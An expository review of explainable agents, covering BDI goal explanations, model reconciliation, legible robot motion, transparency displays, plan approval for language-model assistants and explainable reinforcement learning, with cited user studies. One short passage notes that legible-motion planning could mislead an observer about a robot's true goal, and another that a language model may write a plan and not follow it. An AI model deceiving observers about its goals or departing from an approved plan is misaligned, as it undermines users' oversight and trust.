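Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store their reasoning in the terms people use to describe each other. Beliefs are the agent's information about its situation, and they may be wrong. Desires are the results it wants to bring about, and intentions are the goals it is now pursuing, usually together with a plan. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo et al., 2021) illustrates the appeal of this approach with the example of a boy who opens a window. We can explain his action by saying that he believed someone was outside or that he wanted to see who it was, and a BDI agent can give both kinds of explanation from its log.

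A programmer usually arranges the agent's goals in a tree. For a robot that makes pancakes, part of the tree might be:

- Make pancakes (in this order)
  - Gather the ingredients (all of these, in any order)
    - Fetch the flour
    - Fetch the eggs
    - Fetch the milk
  - Mix the batter (one of these)
    - Use the electric mixer
    - Use the whisk
  - Fry the batter

The robot works down the tree. It adopts the top goal because its owner has asked for pancakes, fetches the ingredients, and then must choose between the mixer and the whisk. It believes the mixer is broken, so it picks up the whisk. The log records each goal, the belief that led the robot to choose a branch, and the action.

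When the owner asks why it picked up the whisk, an explanation program finds that action in the log and works back up. It passes the broken mixer, the goal of mixing the batter, the goal of making pancakes and the owner's request. All of these are true reasons, but a robot that recited them after every action would be unbearable. The developer therefore needs a rule for choosing which to report. Three simple rules give different answers:

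- **The goal directly above the action:** "to mix the batter".
- **The belief that enabled the action:** "because the mixer is broken".
- **The next goal or action:** "so that I can fry the batter".

Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010) compared these rules in *Do You Get It?*, using an agent that cooked pancakes. According to their slides, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, 30 people took part, ten for each rule. Everyone rated explanations of the same 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness, then built their own explanations from the elements in the tree.

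Explanations that gave the goal directly above the action did slightly better on average, but the best rule depended on the action. For some steps that the agent could take in any order, people preferred to hear what came next. The explanations people composed themselves suggested that explaining any action required at least one element besides its goal. For a step in a sequence, this was the belief that enabled it.

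Broekens and colleagues also concluded that where an agent picks one of several options, programmers should make the goal above those options meaningful to users. If the programmer had labelled that part of the pancake tree "choose a method" instead of "mix the batter", the robot would explain that it picked up the whisk in order to choose a method.

The experiment had only ten raters per rule and one simple task, so it cannot show which rule is best. It also measured only whether people liked the explanations. This is less worrying than it would be for a language model, because every candidate explanation came from the agent's own goals and beliefs and was therefore true. A true explanation can still be incomplete, though, and an owner told only "to mix the batter" would probably also want to know about the mixer.

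Real agents often pursue several goals at once, which makes it harder to tell which goal explains an action. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, built a prototype for robots that may switch from one plan to another and back. They gave every intention an identification number so that the program would not explain an action by a plan that happened to be running at the same time. The explanation stops at the reason the agent selected a plan or took on an intention, and the user can click to go further back. This lets the program identify which goal an action served, but a user may also want to know why that goal came before another. Montese, in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, notes that existing methods often assume a single goal or a set of independent ones.

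### Correcting the user's model

A good explanation also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who asks why a hospital robot took a longer route probably thinks a shorter one was open, so a list of the robot's goals will not help. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats the explanation as a correction to the user's understanding of the task.

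In automated planning, a model lists the actions that an agent can take, the conditions that each requires, and its effects and cost, along with the starting situation and the goal. The agent plans with one model, M_A, while the user judges the plan with another, M_U. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan cannot work there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent has chosen a plan that is optimal in its own model:

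C(π, M_A) = C*(M_A)

The plan puzzles the user because something else looks cheaper in theirs:

C(π, M_U) > C*(M_U)

An explanation E is a set of corrections, each of which replaces one item in the user's model with the corresponding item from the agent's. It succeeds if the plan becomes optimal in the corrected model:

C(π, M_U + E) = C*(M_U + E)

The aim is to find the smallest set that achieves this. Suppose that the robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, and there are three routes:

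| Route | Agent's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | blocked | 3 minutes |
| Service corridor | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Courtyard | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |

The robot takes the service corridor, but the user expected it to take the main corridor. The user believes the main corridor takes three minutes, the service corridor five and the courtyard seven, and is wrong about all three routes. Correcting the times for the service corridor and the courtyard would not help, because the main corridor would still look best. If the user learns that the main corridor is blocked, the service corridor becomes the best remaining route in their model. "The main corridor is blocked" is therefore the smallest explanation, and the robot does not need to correct the other two errors.

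The user may be puzzled again later if they learn that the service corridor takes eight minutes, not five, because the courtyard, which they believe takes seven, then looks better. The robot's explanation was true but no longer justifies its route. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define explanations that still hold after any further true corrections. Here the robot would have to add that the courtyard takes nine minutes, so that the service corridor remains the best route whether the user thinks it takes five minutes or eight.

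Finding the smallest set can take a lot of computation. Two models that differ in n places allow 2ⁿ sets of corrections, which is more than a million for 20 differences, and testing each set means solving a planning problem. The agent also needs M_U. A hospital might approximate it with an old floor plan, but it is unlikely to have a record of what a particular visitor believes.

Model reconciliation explains why a plan is good, given the agent's model. It does not describe how the agent found the plan, and it passes on any mistakes in the model. If the main corridor reopened an hour ago, the robot will wrongly tell the user that it is closed, although the user can check this claim. The requirement that corrections come from the agent's model matters because, without it, the robot could justify its route just as briefly by claiming that the service corridor takes two minutes.

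### "Why not this plan?"

An agent can let the user propose an alternative instead of guessing what the user believes. Researchers call this alternative a foil, and they call an answer that compares it with the agent's plan a contrastive explanation. The agent runs the foil through its own model and reports either that an action fails or that the foil does worse overall on the measure the agent is minimizing, such as time. If a user asked the hospital robot "why not the courtyard?", it would answer that the courtyard route takes nine minutes instead of eight. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bridging the Gap* that the agent can switch to the foil if it is at least as good as the original plan. Users can therefore contest a plan by asking about a foil, but only if they can think of one.

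Such answers require conditions and costs that the agent can put into words, and many agents have neither. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) observe in *ASQ-IT* that MYCIN-style answers are harder to provide for systems that do not represent their knowledge in logic. Sreedharan and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and learn a small, readable model alongside it that uses the user's own concepts.

One of their test cases is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent's plan is to jump over a skull and go on to a key, at a total cost of 20. The user asks why it does not simply walk left, which would take it into the skull. The system then works as follows:

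1. The user has already named some concepts, such as "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". For each one, a classifier has learned from examples to detect whether it is true in a given state of the game.
2. The system runs the user's plan and finds the first action that fails, in this case moving left.
3. It lists the concepts that were false at that moment. Any of them could be the missing condition.
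4. It makes random moves from points along the two plans, looking for states in which moving left succeeds. If the move succeeds without the key, then holding the key cannot be a condition, and the system crosses it off. The ladder goes the same way.
5. It reports a concept that is still on the list. Moving left failed because there was a skull on the left. If the list is empty, the system reports that the user's concepts are not enough to explain the failure.

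To explain an action's cost, the system looks for the lowest value that cost takes in states where certain concepts are true. The researchers added an "attack" action to the game. If a user asks why the agent does not attack the skull, the system answers that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

The system can usefully report that its vocabulary is inadequate, whereas a method that always had to answer would give the ladder or the key as the reason. Random sampling can still lead to a wrong explanation, since an irrelevant concept stays on the list if it happens to be true in every successful sample. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence for each explanation and withhold any below a threshold.

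However, the explanation describes the game more than the agent. Walking into the skull does fail, but an agent that had learned to jump at that spot without representing the skull would get the same explanation. The user learns why their own plan fails, which may be all they wanted, but the explanation does not show that the agent compared the two plans or that it represents skulls and ladders.

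### Are such agents transparent by construction?

A readable model does not make an agent's reasoning plain to its user, for several reasons that the systems above show. Supporters often claim that explicit models make an agent transparent by design, and the claim is partly right. MYCIN could reach a conclusion only through its rules, so a developer who read the rules knew what it could conclude. A language-model agent may write a readable plan before it acts, but nothing comparable forces its next action to follow from the plan.

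A log of an agent's reasoning can be too long to use. Koeman and colleagues' prototype writes seven log entries when a robot adopts the goal of holding a piece of rubble. To make the log usable, they filtered out what they thought users would not want to hear, including the fact that the earlier steps of a plan had succeeded. Someone has to make such choices for every large agent, and users see only the filtered log.

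Some reasons are missing however much the user reads, because the program does not contain them. When several plans suit a situation, the programming language behind that prototype by default takes the one that comes first in the program. The programmer may have had an excellent reason for that order, but a user who asks why the robot chose one suitable plan over another cannot learn it from the program, just as the doctor who asked about the order of MYCIN's questions could not.

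Users may also not understand the program's vocabulary. Koeman and colleagues had to write a dictionary for each application to translate the program's terms into English. The dictionary for a drone that inspects oil rigs turns `enactRoute(route2, t2)` into "enact route2 with target t2". The drone's developers thought such explanations would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in drones and offshore inspection, but nobody had yet formally tested them on users. A passer-by would learn very little from them. The meaning of a familiar word can also change. In MYCIN, "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample, though the rules still worked. Clancey concluded in 1993 that being a "glass box" depends on how a design fits the practices of the people who use it, and is not a property of the representation itself.

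An agent with readable goals and plans may also depend on opaque components. In the prototype, a chain of reasons can end with the statement that the robot perceived something. If a neural network classified the corridor as blocked from a camera image, the explanation "I turned round because the corridor is blocked" is faithful to the planning but doesn't explain why the network detected an obstruction. A user who can see that the corridor is empty needs that explanation, and the goal tree doesn't contain it.

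Finally, people have to write the model and keep it up to date. That is feasible for a hospital robot with three routes, but much harder for an assistant that may have to use any website. In the aquarium example, if a developer had made residency a condition for each ticket price, the agent would have needed a belief about where the children lived before choosing a price, and the display could have shown the teacher that belief. But the developer would have had to foresee that residency mattered, because an explicit model can reveal only the assumptions that it has terms for.

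## Making an agent's intentions visible before and during action

Users can prevent an agent's mistakes only if they learn what it is about to do in time to stop it. A nurse who shares a corridor with a hospital robot, for example, needs to know which way it will turn before it turns. Robots can show some of this through how they move, but software agents mostly have to display it on a screen.

### Motion that shows where a robot is heading

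When two people clear a table together, each can usually tell from the other's hand what it is reaching for. Most robots plan their movements only to reach a goal without hitting anything. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that matter to somebody watching:

- Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.
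- Motion is *legible* if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual handwriting, with little effort, but take more care over a note that someone else has to read.

To plan either kind of motion, the robot needs an estimate of what the observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficiency, so they give every path ξ a cost C[ξ], such as its length. The most predictable path to a goal is then the cheapest one. For legibility, the robot estimates how probable each goal G looks to an observer who has seen only the part of the path from the start S to the current position Q:

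P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) × exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

P(G) is how probable the goal seemed beforehand, V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to the goal, V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G through the path seen so far with the cost of going there directly. The bigger the detour that path would be on the way to a goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

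Suppose that a robot is reaching for one of two cups. Both are 60 cm ahead of its hand, one 25 cm to the left and the other 25 cm to the right, so each is 65 cm away. The observer thinks them equally likely at first. Let the cost be the length of the path, with one unit for every 5 cm. (A smaller unit would describe an observer who finds detours more surprising.) Because the cups start at the same distance, only the distances still to go, d, make a difference:

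P(right cup) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_left − d_right) / 5))

The robot wants the right-hand cup. After its hand has travelled 15 cm, the two paths compare as follows:

| Path | Distance to right cup | Distance to left cup | Probability of right cup | Total length of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 50.0 cm | 55.5 cm | 75% | 65 cm |
| 15 cm sideways to the right, then straight to the cup | 60.8 cm | 72.1 cm | 91% | 76 cm |

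The second path is 11 cm longer, and at this point the hand is farther from the cup, but the observer is surer of the goal because a hand reaching for the left cup would be unlikely to start by moving away from it. The second path is also less predictable, because an observer who knew the goal would have expected a straight line.

A legible planner looks for the path with the highest average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

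Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the beginning, when the observer most needs the information. Towards the end, any path makes the goal obvious.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggerating a robot's motion helped people inexperienced with robots read its intent only while its path stayed within a set limit of unpredictability. Beyond that limit, people found the movement confusing and became less confident. The formula cannot represent this confusion because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list, whereas someone who sees the hand swing far out to the right may decide it is reaching for neither cup. The planner therefore needs a cap on how far a path may depart from the expected one.

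### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion helps people work with a robot. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Every participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion, and "functional" motion, which merely reached the cup without a collision. The main test came in the third of four orders, when the cups stood close together and farther from the robot. All the movements took the same time, so legible motion could not do better simply by being faster.

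Teamwork was most fluent with legible motion, less fluent with predictable motion, and least fluent with functional motion. But the comparison put functional motion at a disadvantage, because its planner produces a different path each time and the researchers deliberately picked the least legible from a small set. The advantage of legible over predictable motion is more informative, though the researchers chose that arrangement of cups because it was ambiguous. With cups far apart, a direct reach should make the goal clear early enough.

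Participants also tended to feel that the motion they found easier to work with had matched their expectations, so they considered the legible motion predictable too. In a follow-up where nobody had to guess the goal, people did rate the direct path as more predictable. Some participants thought the functional motion showed the robot searching for something or trying to deceive them. Designers should be careful about asking users whether an agent behaved as expected, because the answer may depend on how well the work went.

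Legible motion communicates a robot's goal, but not the reason for it. It does so faithfully because the planner starts from the robot's actual goal, but the same mathematics would work for a false one. A planner could maximize the probability that an observer assigns to the left cup for as long as possible while heading for the right one. Dragan and Srinivasa describe their advance as getting to "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this", and a deceptive robot would need the same knowledge.

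The method also depends on knowing what each observer regards as efficient, which Dragan and Srinivasa call a key challenge. Model reconciliation has a similar difficulty because it requires estimating what the user believes.

### Three levels of information

A web assistant's click on "Buy" has no visible approach that a user could read, so the user depends on a display. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what the display should contain in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. They began from situation awareness, a concept from research on people who operate complex machines. It covers noticing what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Their model has three corresponding levels of information about an agent, illustrated here with the aquarium tickets:

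- **Level 1: current state, goals and proposed actions.** "Next step: buy 56 tickets at the residents' price."
- **Level 2: the reasoning behind those actions, and the constraints the agent considered.** "The request does not mention residency. The residents' price was the first on the page."
- **Level 3: projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty.** "If some of the children live outside the state, the aquarium may charge extra on arrival."

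An alert teacher could have caught the mistake from the words "residents' price" at level 1. The mistake would have been much harder to miss at level 3, which connects the price to something the teacher cares about. Level 3 is also the hardest for the agent, which has to recognise that its choice of price is uncertain and work out the possible consequences.

A display does not need to include every level. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning.

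They want operators to have calibrated trust, which means accepting the agent's good proposals and overriding the bad ones. They don't expect a more transparent agent to earn more trust, because an operator ought to trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. An operator can err by overriding a good proposal, accepting a bad one, or correctly rejecting a bad one but replacing it with another bad one. A display of the agent's reasoning may do little to prevent the last of these errors.

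### Do operators make better decisions?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested displays with different amounts of information. Participants played an operator who sends a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent's first choice was right in five of each eight missions. In the other three, it was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

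As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found the system more usable. The extra information did not slow their responses or increase their workload, which Mercado and colleagues measured both objectively and by asking the participants. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses.

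The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in performance, because the agent made the same proportion of mistakes at every level. Participants may have had good reason to trust it more, since it is safer to rely on an agent whose errors are easy to catch. Alternatively, the detailed display may have impressed them. The improvement in performance favours the first explanation, but deciding between them would require analysing the missions where the agent was right separately from those where it was wrong.

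Two further studies of displays based on Chen's model, reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), found that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display also included uncertainty. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a failure, because a user who learns that an agent is unsure has no reason to trust it more.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the operator's main display. The benefits looked most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, and in those roles transparency did not add to their workload.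 The review does not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored an agent.

The evidence they reviewed is also narrow. About half of the experiments had military settings, and eight used Chen's model. Two earlier reviews, each of five experiments, had found inconsistent results, partly because researchers disagreed about which information belonged to which level. "Level 2" might therefore mean different things in different experiments.

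Designers must also decide whether to show everything or let users choose. Vered, Howe and colleagues compared the two approaches with 36 students, in a paper in the proceedings of *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, a 2018 workshop at OZCHI, an Australian conference on human–computer interaction. The task resembled Mercado's, but participants could also answer that neither of the agent's plans was suitable. They had to go through the agent's information in a fixed order in one version and could open whichever level they wanted in the other.

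Participants who could choose responded about 15% faster and trusted the agent more, with an average rating of 4.04 against 3.66. Their performance score was 55%, against 51% for the fixed order, but this difference could be due to chance. They therefore trusted the agent more without clearly making better decisions, which is a poor result if the goal is calibrated trust. Information on demand also helps only users who know what to look for, so the agent should probably warn users about a risky assumption whether or not they ask.

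### Plans that the user approves

Users of some language-model assistants also approve plans, as the operators in these experiments did. The assistant lists the steps it intends to take, and the user can edit the list before the assistant starts. Users seem to like such previews. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) cites research in which programmers found an assistant's previews and short rationales useful.

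In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) examined whether involving users in planning and execution leads them to trust an assistant when they should. In a simulated environment, 248 people used a language-model assistant for six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The assistant first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers compared different degrees of user involvement in each stage. This arrangement worked well when the plan was good and users took part in the execution where necessary. But a plan that only seemed plausible could easily lead users to misplace their trust.

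Users who are asked to approve a plan may therefore still miss what is wrong with it. Mercado's operators could check the agent's proposal against outside information, such as the commander's intent. Someone who asks an assistant to handle an unfamiliar task may have no such information, and a well-written list of steps gives little indication of which step will fail.

A plan shown in advance can also miss choices that arise only during the task. A plan for the aquarium tickets might have been to open the aquarium's website, find the prices, calculate the total and buy the tickets. The teacher would have rightly approved it, since every step was sensible. But the choice between residents' and non-residents' prices arose only when the assistant opened the price page, so the plan could not have included it unless the assistant already knew how aquariums set their prices. The assistant would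 have had to show the teacher a second preview just before the purchase, with the price category and the assumption behind it.

An agent should probably interrupt the user only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and when it learns something that changes the plan. If it asks for approval at every step, the user may stop reading the requests after approving dozens of harmless ones. The agent could read any number of web pages without asking, but it would need approval to spend the school's money.

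An approved plan also has to constrain the agent, but a language model can write a plan and then not follow it. The developer can enforce part of the plan with ordinary software outside the model that blocks any purchase above the approved amount or from a different seller. This check makes part of the preview dependable, though it doesn't make the model's reasoning clearer. It would still have allowed the aquarium purchase, because the teacher had approved that amount and seller.

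### Why an assistant stayed silent

When an agent decides not to act, the user usually sees no sign of that decision. The ticket assistant did not ask where the children lived, and the teacher had no way of knowing that it could have asked. Khan and colleagues built an assistant called SpotMe to study what happens when users can see such decisions.

SpotMe is a browser extension that helps people explore data without waiting for a request. Every 15 seconds, it sends a language model the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model decides whether to stay silent, offer help, or help directly. It considers how strong the evidence is, how much the help could add, what might go wrong if it stays silent, and how disruptive an interruption would be. An "Audit" panel lists the times SpotMe stepped in and a selection of the times it did not, with the evidence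 and a stated reason for each.

In one of Khan and colleagues' illustrations, a user has turned off help with interpretation and then mentions rumours about a county whose figures they are about to read. The panel shows that SpotMe would have suggested a more cautious reading, but made no suggestion because of the user's setting.

Sixteen people tried SpotMe in sessions of about 90 minutes, using a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States. They worked with the assistant first, then examined the panel, then adjusted the settings. Before seeing the panel, some thought SpotMe's silence was a delay or that it was waiting for a question, but afterwards they described the silence as a decision. All 16 agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe decided when to step in, with an average rating of 6.44 out of 7.

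Participants sometimes understood a decision but disagreed with it. One approved of SpotMe staying silent once but responded to another silence with "Don't stay silent next time". Users could only change SpotMe's general settings, so they could not correct a particular decision. Another participant did not want a passing reaction to affect SpotMe's later behaviour, which suggests that an assistant should ask before it treats a complaint as a lasting instruction.

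Five participants could see what SpotMe had observed but not how it had drawn conclusions about them from those observations. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and wondered whether it was going by the time between clicks or the movement of the cursor.

The high ratings measure how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful. Khan and colleagues describe the panel as an account of evidence and justification for the user, not a trace of the model's hidden reasoning. Some of its entries have firmer support. If the user has switched off a source of information, such as speech, the software removes it before the model receives any input, so it cannot have influenced the decision. Ordinary code also enforces the user's limit on how far SpotMe may go, and records both the action the model proposed and what the limit allowed.

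When participants chose the settings they would want on their own computers, seven allowed SpotMe to help directly, four wanted it to ask first and two wanted it to stay silent unless they called on it. The other three said it would depend on the situation. One of those who allowed direct help thought answering each request for permission could become "tedious and annoying". Another participant switched from direct help to asking first, partly because the panel would let them check later what SpotMe had held back. But everyone saw the panel before choosing, so the study cannot show whether the panel changed people's choices in general.

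Nine participants left all of SpotMe's sources of information on, but four of them still allowed it only to ask or stay silent. These four were content for the assistant to follow their work closely as long as it did not interrupt. A single setting for how proactive the assistant should be would not have let them express that preference.

Visibility also created work for some participants, who adapted their behavior once they knew what SpotMe could detect. One highlighted text "on purpose" because SpotMe was tracking clicks, and another started asking leading questions. Three more expected to need extra effort if they turned off one of its sources, and one of them thought clicking and scrolling more deliberately would be "a little bit … tiring". Khan and colleagues call this legibility work. Only five of the 16 participants did this work or expected to, and they had to think aloud during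 the sessions anyway. Still, it reverses the arrangement in the tea experiment, where the robot took the longer path so that a person could read its intentions.

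## Explaining policies learned by trial and error

A robot arm can exaggerate its reach towards a cup because someone gave its planner a goal. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may store no such goal. Training adjusts the numbers in its neural network until its choices earn more reward, and the finished network turns a situation into an action with no readable plan in between. There is therefore no recorded reason to show a user who asks why the agent acted.

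Researchers have proposed many ways to explain policies learned by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 176 works that explain an agent's policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance carries over from research on explaining classifiers, which usually covers either one decision or the whole model. Of 238 papers that fall directly within the field, only 55 report a user study.

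### Splitting the expected reward into parts

An agent's action value, Q, is a single number, so it hides what the agent expects to gain and lose. In a racing game, for example, it does not reveal whether a car swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out that many rewards are naturally a sum of several types, but the agent usually receives only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the types apart. The agent learns a separate value for each type and still picks the action with the highest total:

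Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_cost(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a)

Suppose that a delivery robot can take a short route through a busy ward (action a) or a longer route around it (action b), and has learned these values:

| Type of reward | Action a | Action b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Cost | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Safety | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The last column shows why the robot chose action a. It expects the action to save time, at some expense and some risk. A real agent may have ten or more types of reward, which is a lot to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shortest sufficient reason. They add up the chosen action's disadvantages, here 1 + 1 = 2, and then add up its advantages, largest first, until the sum exceeds that total. Time alone is enough here, because 3 is greater than 2, so the robot can answer "because it is faster".

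The explanation also includes a short list of drawbacks, to show why each listed advantage was necessary. Without its smallest listed advantage, action a would have 3 − 3 = 0 in its favour, so any single drawback greater than 0 would outweigh what remains. Cost and safety are both drawbacks of size 1, and the definition breaks ties alphabetically, so only cost would be listed. The user would read that action a is faster but costs more, and would not learn about the safety risk. A developer who uses this method in a hospital should make the display always include safety.

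The full table also lets the user dispute how the reward is weighted. Someone who thinks safety deserves more than twice its current weight should prefer action b, provided the forecasts are right.

When an explanation splits an agent's expected reward by type, its accuracy depends on how the agent learned each part. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) learns each part separately, as if the agent would go on to pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent should have moved up, but it moved right, into a wall, until the game ended. The separate values showed that it did this because it expected the treasure whichever way it moved, but also expected gold from among the cliffs after any move that did not end the game. Its policy never led it to that gold.

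The paper's own method first finds the action that is best overall in the next situation, then updates every part assuming the agent will take that action. The paper proves that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, although the network's values came very close to the true ones in the grid world.

Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that even when an HRA agent performs well, its parts do not reflect what its policy will actually earn. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used HRA and checked that their agent learned about as well as without the decomposition, but this does not show that the parts are right.

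The parts can surprise the developer even when they are correct. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues expected an agent close to the ground to care mostly about not crashing. Instead, its decisions depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad, which developers add only to help the agent learn. Another agent had large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive, and this led the researchers to a fault in the training procedure. Such findings are useful to engineers, and Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their interface for experts, leaving non-experts to a separate study.

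The method works only if the reward divides into meaningful types and the agent learned with those types from the start. It also does not show what in the situation led the agent to expect to save time. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method by learning which parts of the state drive each part of the reward.

### Following an action to its effects

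*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent's action by its effects. It uses an action influence graph, in which arrows from cause to effect connect quantities that people understand. Each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. For example, in the graph for an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, the number of supply depots affects the number of units the agent has, which in turn affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.

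The researchers draw the arrows by hand. While the agent trains, the system stores its experiences and fits an equation to each arrow. One equation, for example, uses the agent's number of workers to predict how many depots there will be after it builds one. To answer a "why" question, the system follows the chain from the action to the reward and reports only the first and last links.

Answering a "why not?" question takes an extra step. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, the system uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, then compares them with the actual game. In the researchers' example, those conditions include three depots, and the agent has only one. The system answers that having more supply depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

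Madumal and colleagues tested the graphs on 120 people in four equal groups. One group received explanations from the graph, and another received them from a more detailed version of it. A third received explanations from an older method that only names a variable the action is likely to increase, and the fourth received none. After five short clips of the game, everyone watched eight more and predicted the agent's next action. Participants earned two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know", and none for a wrong prediction.

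The group with the graph averaged 10.9 points out of 16 for predicting the agent's behavior, compared with 9.0 for the older method and 8.5 for no explanation. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8, only slightly less than what the last two groups averaged. The group with the detailed graph averaged 10.2, which was not reliably better than no explanation.

The graph improved participants' predictions, and they rated its explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficiently detailed than those of the older method. But their ratings of their own understanding and their trust in the agent did not differ reliably between groups.

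Like the answers about the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*, these explanations describe the game at least as much as the agent. The equations give the effects of building a depot, and the explanation assumes that the agent built one to get those effects. Madumal and colleagues checked this assumption by using the equations to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, where the agent had only four actions, but about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose movements vary continuously.

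In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) object to the method's strong assumptions, including a causal graph that somebody must supply in advance. They model the calculation that produces the policy, rather than the world the agent acts in. This lets them identify rewards, probabilities or features of the situation as causes of the decision itself. If a self-driving car stops behind a truck, such a model could help show whether the car is waiting for the truck to move or for a chance to pass. But the approach best suits agents that plan from explicit probabilities and rewards, and it would have to be approximate for a network that learned by trial and error.

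### Showing the moments that matter

Before relying on an agent, a user may want to know how it behaves in general. Watching it work takes a long time and shows mostly routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their solution to the videos that sports scouts prepare of a player's key moments. Their program looks for situations where the choice of action makes the most difference, according to the agent's own action values:

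I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Suppose a hospital robot in an empty corridor can take three actions, with values of 10, 9 and 8. The importance of that situation is 2. At the top of a staircase the values are 10, 9 and −50, so the importance is 60, and the summary will show the staircase.

In the experiments, the program ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, replacing the least important of them whenever it found a more important one. It showed each moment in a 40-step clip that ended ten steps after it, so that viewers could see what led up to the moment and what followed. A variant compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so that five nearly identical escapes don't fill the summary.

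Amir and Amir made summaries of three agents that played Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus if they chose the better player.

Participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, probably because the best one took more risks early on. Participants also did better overall with HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly chosen clips, but the advantage was clear only when they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Random clips were enough to tell the best agent from the worst. The two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with either kind of summary, but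 more varied summaries helped with this pair in a second experiment with 48 people.

Participants' confidence did not always match their accuracy. When they compared agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confidently. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

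The summary may omit the most important situations, because the program measures importance by the values the agent gives its actions. A robot that has never learned that stairs are dangerous will give all its actions at the top of the staircase much the same value, so the summary will leave out the staircase, which the hospital needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise important situations, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents.

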